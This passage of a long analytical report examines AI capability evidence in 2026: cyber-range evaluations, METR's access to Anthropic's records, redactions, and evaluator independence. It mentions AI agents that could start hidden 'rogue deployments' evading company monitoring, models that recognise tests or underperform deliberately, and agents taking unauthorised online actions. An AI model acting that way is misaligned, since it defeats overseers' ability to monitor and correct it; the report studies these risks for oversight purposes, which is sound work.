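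The loss record is harder to select in this way because it covers several years of models. OpenAI still chose the test sample, but any new model it adds must be measured on that sample to be comparable. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Outsiders can't use the two curves to rank the companies because the tokens and test data differ, but they can now check whether Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in early 2026.

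## Capability test results and how hard the testers tried: the 2026 cyber evaluations

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, but forecasters of misuse need to know what it can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. For this they rely on capability tests. A model that passes a test can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may be too weak, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. How informative a low score is therefore depends on capability elicitation, the testers' effort to get the most out of the model.

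### Two simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms.

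The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed standard defensive practice and did not deliberately include a way in for attackers. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

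| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

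Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Automated security software was running, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and lacked one Windows protection and the newest security updates. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that the institute had meant to shield. The models still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network.

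The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether they can get in. A model that always succeeded once inside, but got in from outside only 40% of the time, might still score 12 out of 12 on this test. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

The lack of internet access probably also held the models back, and Zorz notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results. The institute describes its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do.

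The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even 12 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate as high as 22%, because a model with that rate would fail all 12 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A forecaster can conclude that the Astra models are much better than Sol, but not that Sol was harmless.

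Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment from September, gave a less alarming picture. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Someone who read only this assessment might have thought well-protected targets were still beyond the model. The two results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different, but outsiders would need to know both testers' tools and budgets to tell how much of the contrast came from effort. The difficulty labels don't help much, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

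The December result matters to an overseer despite its caveats. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute thinks its result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models this rating, particularly on the second criterion. To forecast actual damage, an analyst would also need to know how the models perform against people trying to stop them.

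### How test conditions change a score

Testers switch safeguards off partly to find out what a model will attempt when nothing intervenes, as the AI Security Institute explained in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). With safeguards on, a test may measure refusals instead of skill. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around hacking restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If both models refused at those rates in a capability test and completed half of the tasks they accepted, Astra would score about 4% and Sol about 20%, even though they were equally skilled. The score with safeguards on is the better guide to what ordinary customers can do, but the score with them off matters more if thieves steal the model or its developer uses it internally with fewer restrictions.

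Two versions of a model may share a name but differ in ability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version tested. Ten attempts each are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also solved a simulated industrial control network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no earlier model had solved it.

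Testers also count attempts differently, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows in its notes on about fifteen hacking tests. The UK institute reports the average success rate of single attempts. Anthropic's test on smart contracts, programs that often hold cryptocurrency, counts a success if any of 8 attempts works, and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

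1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16. All three scores are correct, but a forecaster who put them on one graph would mistake the extra attempts for improvement in the model.

How much testers spend on each attempt can matter just as much. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the UK institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Judging by its cost, even the best run used far more than 2.5 million, so the model would probably have scored zero under that limit.

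Testers can also train a model further on examples of a task, which may bring out abilities that prompts miss. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), says this gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. It also warns of two problems that can make scores misleading without testers noticing. A model may have seen the test's answers in training, so that a high score reflects memory, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The evaluator Apollo Research raised the second concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception.

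### What Epoch AI could not settle about Mythos Preview

By June 2026, missing details of this kind had helped cause a public argument. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI collected the public evidence and found that the two sides were partly discussing different models. Some test results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April was much stronger.

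Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the highest possible score, which may be well below 100%. ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 real software flaws, estimates that only 60 to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 52% has succeeded on 80% of the flaws that allow the attack.

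After correcting for such limits and combining the tests into one index, Epoch AI found that the April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Most of these tests measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in this skill.

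It could not say the same about finding flaws, because scores on every test of that skill were already at or near the maximum. Instead it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations looking for flaws, so they were also searching much harder.

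The May figure is about 3.6 times the 2025 level. The organisations would have found no more flaws per dollar than before if their spending on searching had also risen to 3.6 times its earlier level, but 1.8 times as many if it had only doubled. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, learned of just one minor flaw from Mythos Preview and received four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. That suggests older models could already find most flaws, though one unusually well-checked program is too little evidence to be sure.

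Anthropic could have done much to show whether a better model or more spending explained the increase in flaws found. It could have run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget, then published how many real flaws and false alarms each produced. Its partners could have helped by reporting what they spent on searching before and after April. The answer would also have mattered for policy. If Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, restricting access gave defenders a head start. If the extra spending explained most of the increase, attackers with enough money could have found many of the same flaws using models already on sale.

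### Results near the top of a test

METR had a similar problem when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at no less than 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Tokenfeed points out that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test were very long.

A simplified example shows why so few long tasks provide little information about a strong model's ability. Suppose that each of the five would take a person 20 hours, and that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles. A model with a 40-hour time horizon would have 2-to-1 odds of completing each task and would complete 3.3 of the five on average. A model with a 160-hour horizon would have 8-to-1 odds and complete 4.4. A fourfold difference in time horizon would thus lead to only about one more completed task. Rerunning the same five tasks would help only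 a little, since a model often succeeds every time at one task and fails every time at another.

The top of METR's interval is therefore a poor guide to the most the model could do. The uncertainty is large enough to matter for a forecast. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 16 and 55 hours is about seven months of progress.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses results that Anthropic published to estimate a time horizon beyond the limit of METR's test. Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, so the essay infers that the model's time horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. This may be right, but three tasks are weak evidence, because a model with only a 25% chance of completing each would complete at least two about 16% of the time.

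Developers could help by giving evaluators more long tasks. They have records of how long past projects took their staff, so evaluators would not have to pay people to do weeks of work. Developers would have to choose projects that were not in the models' training data.

### How much access outside testers need

Outside testers can make a serious attempt only if the developer gives them enough access and time. The European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but leaves the details open. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to make the term more concrete. Each level includes the access granted at the previous one.

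| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts; read answers and written reasoning; use versions without refusals or filters | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, a description of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Train the model further; see the probability it gives each token | Settings for its tools; detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
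| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Contents of training data; full internal test reports; rules for staff access | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the test results |

Testers with AL1 access can learn about a model only by sampling its answers. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With AL2, they can sometimes calculate a rare answer's probability from the probabilities of its tokens. AL3 adds ways to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator using AL3 access on a closed model.

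They think developers could offer AL2 now. Its main risks are that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that someone might leak a method for removing the model's safeguards. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what testers may take away.

Time has often been the tighter limit. The UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so testers could complete only three in a row in a week. They could run many copies at once, but would have few chances to learn from a failure, improve their tools and try again. For such long tasks, four weeks at AL1 might produce a more trustworthy score than one week at AL3.

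### What testers can keep secret

Attackers can learn from a published test result that an attack is possible and cheap, and how it works. Testers can usually keep the method secret without harming a forecast, but it is harder to hide that an attack is possible without leaving defenders unprepared. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience. They could not have done so if the institute had kept the result to itself. Attackers gain less from the success rate and cost, because they still need a comparable model and a way around its safeguards.

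| Condition | What forecasters need | What testers can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version they tested and how it differs from the one on sale | How the developer trained it |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and preferably a score for each case | Methods of defeating them |
| Tools | What kinds the model had and how much they raised the score | Code and prompts |
| Attempts | The number of attempts and successes | Records of successful attacks |
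| Spending | Token limit, typical cost, and whether scores were still rising at the limit | Almost nothing |
| Further training | Whether testers did any, and its effect | Training examples |
| Test contamination | Whether the tasks or answers were public, and scores on new tasks | The tasks themselves |
| Recognising the test | How often the model showed signs of it, and how testers checked | The clues that gave the test away |

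Keeping tasks secret also stops future models from learning the answers from them, but it makes errors harder to find. Few readers could have discovered the setup mistake in Zero Energy on their own, and they know about it because the institute admitted it. A second evaluator with access to the full records could look for such mistakes without making the tasks public.

Some details need to be withheld only temporarily. If a model finds an unknown flaw in real software during a test, the testers should tell the software's maintainers first and describe the flaw publicly only after a fix is available. They can publish the model's success rate in the meantime. Testers can also round sensitive figures. Forecasters would lose almost nothing if the institute had reported a cost of "under $200" instead of $168. They would be badly misled, however, by a report of a failure that omitted the test's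 budget.

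## Private access and redacted evidence: METR at Anthropic

Even a well-described capability test measures only one finished model. Most of the evidence on how quickly a company's models are improving, and why, is in its training records and in what its staff know. METR gained access to such evidence twice in 2026, first in a short pilot with four companies and then in an eleven-week study of research acceleration at Anthropic. In both, the companies had some control over what the public could read.

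### The pilot with four companies

METR had been preparing for such work since the previous year. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists risk assessment as one of its three main lines of work, all of which should inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it.

The pilot ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house and read those models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR assessed whole companies instead of particular models, so it can repeat the exercise on a schedule without waiting for a product launch. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview during the pilot, and a review timed to public releases would have come too late to cover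 the start of that use.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this resistance to grow substantially within months.

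METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could release, and METR wrote the public report. Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They could still redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved its information for release, it could also withdraw from the pilot without any announcement.

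Letting companies withdraw silently can bias the results. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four have a serious weakness. If two of those four withdraw, readers will see a weakness at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many companies started, but with so few frontier developers, publishing that number might reveal who had left.

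METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The result is useful for forecasting the general level of risk in early 2026, but it would be of little help to an official deciding which company to inspect first.

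### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, using staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR's list of what it received from Anthropic, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, and test scores for unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams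 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, though METR got more access than it expected. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. The check would probably have changed forecasts of AI progress very little, but it would have shown an overseer whether safety work was keeping up.

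METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Some of the most useful data Anthropic gave METR were the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With these dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

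More importantly, the dates helped to show whether the faster pace would last. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible, whereas the public models alone could support a single jump, with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that would otherwise take three years would take about 19 months.

### How METR arrived at twice the old rate

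METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the method of turning test results into an index. When METR varied its assumptions, including how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

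A simplified example shows why assumptions about task difficulty matter so much. Suppose a company's best score on a test rises from 40% to 50% in one year and from 80% to 90% in a later year. If the test has equal numbers of tasks at every level of difficulty, the company made the same progress in both years. If the difficulties instead bunch in the middle, following the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, few tasks remain at the hard end, and the later rise requires exactly twice as much improvement as the earlier one. Two analysts with the same scores could therefore disagree about whether the pace of progress had doubled or stayed the same. The choice of assumption matters most for the newest models, because they are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's tests.

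When METR included models from all developers in the index, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do, which would give less reason to lower the estimate.

METR then combined the index with interviews and private data. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those whose results a program or another model can grade. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising either, and forecasters would get very different dates from these figures.

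| Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Source of the figure | Time needed for three years' progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest index estimate under other assumptions | 2.7 years |
| 1.3 | Lower figure that would not surprise METR | 2.3 years |
| 1.4 | Index with all developers' models | 2.1 years |
| 1.9 | Main index estimate | 1.6 years |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 1.5 years |
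| 3 | Higher figure that would not surprise METR | 1 year |

If a milestone was three years away in November 2026 at the old rate, Anthropic would reach it in early 2029 at 1.3 times that rate, in May 2028 at twice the rate, and in November 2027 at three times. These dates assume that the rate stays constant, so Anthropic would reach the milestone sooner in each case if acceleration continues.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

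METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI caused most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

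If progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). If AI supplies only half of the increase, the factor is about 1.3. A forecaster who expects AI's contribution to grow with each new model while hiring stays steady would therefore learn nearly as much from a better estimate of AI's share as from a better estimate of the total increase.

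In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra used a different method to reach a similar figure, estimating that sustaining a doubling of overall progress would take perhaps ten times the labour. She had calculated that the doubling would initially take four to nine times the labour, but reasoned that researchers who work faster use up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more.

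The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled. If progress were instead 1.3 times as fast as before, with half of earlier progress coming from algorithms and training compute still growing at its old rate, algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast as before. In Cotra's model, the initial increase in labour would then be about 2.6-fold. The poll answers support the higher rates, but METR treats them as very loose evidence.

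METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that researchers nonetheless described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. METR found no shortage of compute or data that would hold back further acceleration.

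### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's report. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below compares what METR published on each subject with what the public version lacks.

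| Subject | In the public version | Not in the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capabilities | Index estimates that include unreleased models | Key intermediate measures from model development |
| Better algorithms | The conclusion that training compute does not explain the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's contribution | The 80% guess, interview remarks and poll results | Figures for separate stages of training |
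| Limits on progress | The conclusion that METR found no clear bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| Future models | Researchers' remarks about "signs of life" | Forecasts |

The estimates of algorithmic progress would probably do the most to narrow the 1.3-to-3 range. Under the same assumptions about algorithms and training compute, overall rates of 1.3, 2 and 3 require algorithms to improve 1.6, 3 and 5 times as fast as before. Those figures are far enough apart that even a rough estimate could rule one out. Anthropic could publish only the ratio of the new pace to the old one, without describing any algorithms.

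Intermediate measures such as pretraining loss could also help. Pretraining loss has no maximum score that models are about to reach, and analysts can calculate it without guessing how difficult each test task is. To check the 80% figure, outsiders would need Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up each stage, along with data on changes in staff numbers and in compute for experiments.

Details of bottlenecks and forecasts would help analysts more in predicting how long the current rate of progress will last than in estimating the rate itself. Davidson raises the possibility that some algorithms may work only in very large training runs, in which case progress would slow if companies could not keep enlarging those runs. He counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this, but he can't see what METR examined.

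Ruling out even one rate would be valuable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the three rates are equally likely and wants to date a milestone that would be three years away at the old rate. The three rates give waiting times of 28, 18 and 12 months, so her typical error (the standard deviation) is about six and a half months. If the withheld evidence ruled out the slowest rate, her typical error would fall to three months.

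METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain about it. Outsiders would therefore still disagree somewhat even after full disclosure. METR could show how far its own team disagreed by publishing each member's estimate of the rate and of AI's share, which would do Anthropic almost no harm.

### What Anthropic said in February, August and November

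METR had already criticised how Anthropic presented its evidence on automated research. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

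The small sample was probably a more serious problem than the miscount. If 20 people answered a survey and none thought a model could do a researcher's job, the share of all staff who thought so could still be as high as 14%. With 19 answers instead of 20, that limit rises only to 15%. The staff could also be wrong, even if they all agreed.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. With only the report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was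 right to leave this evidence out.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By October, METR believed that such a speedup had happened.

Anthropic's August report did address acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes its statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

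METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in that version pointed to a figure of 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

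The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial for most forecasts, but "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds like a definite no. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is 1.97 and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. She would then see a 46% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. Even if she lowered this to a third because Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, an overseer would have good reason to start preparing.

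Anthropic's sentence may still have been literally true. It concerned how much AI sped up the research, which METR's October guesses put at a factor of about 1.7. METR's broader complaint was that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

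According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe its models improving, or expect them to improve, at least twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's public report, Cotra thought the company had already met it.

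Her reading depends on how much of the doubling must come from AI. If the rate of progress has exactly doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. At that share, AI alone would double the rate only if the total reached 2.25 times the old level. On a looser reading, AI only has to be the main cause, and METR's central guesses satisfy that. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by publishing the calculation it uses.

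On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Overseers get earlier warning from an expectation than from an observation, but outsiders have a harder time checking it, because Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence missing from METR's public report.

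### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

Six weeks before METR's report appeared, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thought it was premature to focus on whether evaluators could verify companies' safety claims, as much of the public debate then did, because the claims were mostly too vague to prove or disprove and there were no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She therefore wanted evaluators to work more like scientists, who test hypotheses and publish results so that others can reach their own conclusions. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on every difficult question.

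She also argued that outside scientists would weigh safety against speed differently from company employees, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. Private sharing between companies could not provide this outside judgment, and she says companies have tried such sharing and found it very difficult. She accepts that protecting trade secrets makes complete transparency impossible.

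Anthropic's main reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

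Anthropic's reason for withholding details is stronger here than it would be in a study of safeguards. If an evaluator explains why a company's models are improving twice as fast, rivals may learn to do the same. An account of how well a monitoring system works may instead help them build a better one, which is one of the benefits Cotra hopes for. It therefore seems reasonable to withhold the exact methods behind recent progress, even if one accepts most of Cotra's argument.

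Withholding every measurement of the results is harder to justify. Competitors already knew the most provocative fact, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They would learn little more about how Anthropic had done it from the ratio between the old and new pace of algorithmic progress. But METR warns that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information, so releasing measurements would not work for every item.

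Delaying disclosure could protect methods that rivals will eventually discover anyway. For instance, Anthropic might agree to release most of the redacted evidence after a year. Historians and modellers would benefit, and people could check how good METR's judgement was. But if Anthropic were progressing at twice its old rate, it would make two years' worth of progress during that year, so forecasters would get the evidence too late for decisions about 2027.

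Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR. Its staff changed their minds, which counts in its favour. Mowshowitz says they had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for data to support a view they already held. But Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

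A few more people could examine the evidence without anyone publishing it. A second evaluator could study the same records and estimate the rate before seeing METR's answer. If its estimate was also about 2, forecasters could be more confident that the result did not depend on one team's choices, though an error in Anthropic's data might affect both estimates. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then ask directly about the forecasts and bottlenecks, but forecasters would benefit only if Congress published some of the answers.

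### The terms of access

On October 15, while the acceleration study was under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

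| | Pilot, February to March | Acceleration study, August to October | Embedded team, announced in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could use | Internal models and private information from four companies | Records and interviews at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| What a company could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Information in predefined sensitive categories |
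| Control over conclusions | Companies could not veto the public report | METR had sole control | Anthropic has no veto |

The embedded team's terms are better for the public than those of the acceleration study, because they limit redactions to certain categories. The improvement may be small, since Anthropic decides which information belongs in those categories. If a category covers compute or training information, both of which Anthropic calls commercially sensitive, the company could remove much the same evidence as it did in November. An independent person with access to the records could rule on disputed redactions, but Anthropic would lose the final say over its own secrets, so it may not agree unless a law requires it.

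In return, Anthropic asks evaluators to be independent and says they should hold no equity in the company they assess. It compares them to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But those examiners act for a government that can compel a bank to admit them, while METR depends on an invitation, and a company that dislikes its findings can choose another evaluator. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

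Access by itself doesn't make an assessment reliable. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators also need consistent methods and expertise suited to the system. Without consistent methods, nobody can compare their results. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If another evaluator measured OpenAI's acceleration from a different starting date, or with a different index, forecasters could not tell which company was accelerating more. Evaluators could agree on one baseline period without any company revealing new information.

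### When employees talk to evaluators

An evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that all three dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

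The public doesn't know what the researchers told METR or exactly which rules OpenAI believes they broke, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company needs some limits on what its staff share, even with a trusted evaluator. But the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, employees may also say less to evaluators, including things OpenAI would have allowed them to say.

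An evaluator would struggle to detect this kind of silence. METR could tell readers where Anthropic had redacted its report, but it could not have reported a fact that an employee withheld in an interview. Companies could reduce the problem by giving staff a written list of subjects they may discuss with an evaluator without asking permission, and naming someone who can quickly rule on anything else. The evaluator could then publish how many requests the company refused, and on which subjects, without revealing the answers.

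## Incident records: OpenAI's agents and the months before disclosure

Outsiders can learn of an AI incident from the developer, from the people it affected, or by finding the evidence themselves. In the summer of 2026, outsiders learned in all three ways that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

### Who knew, and when

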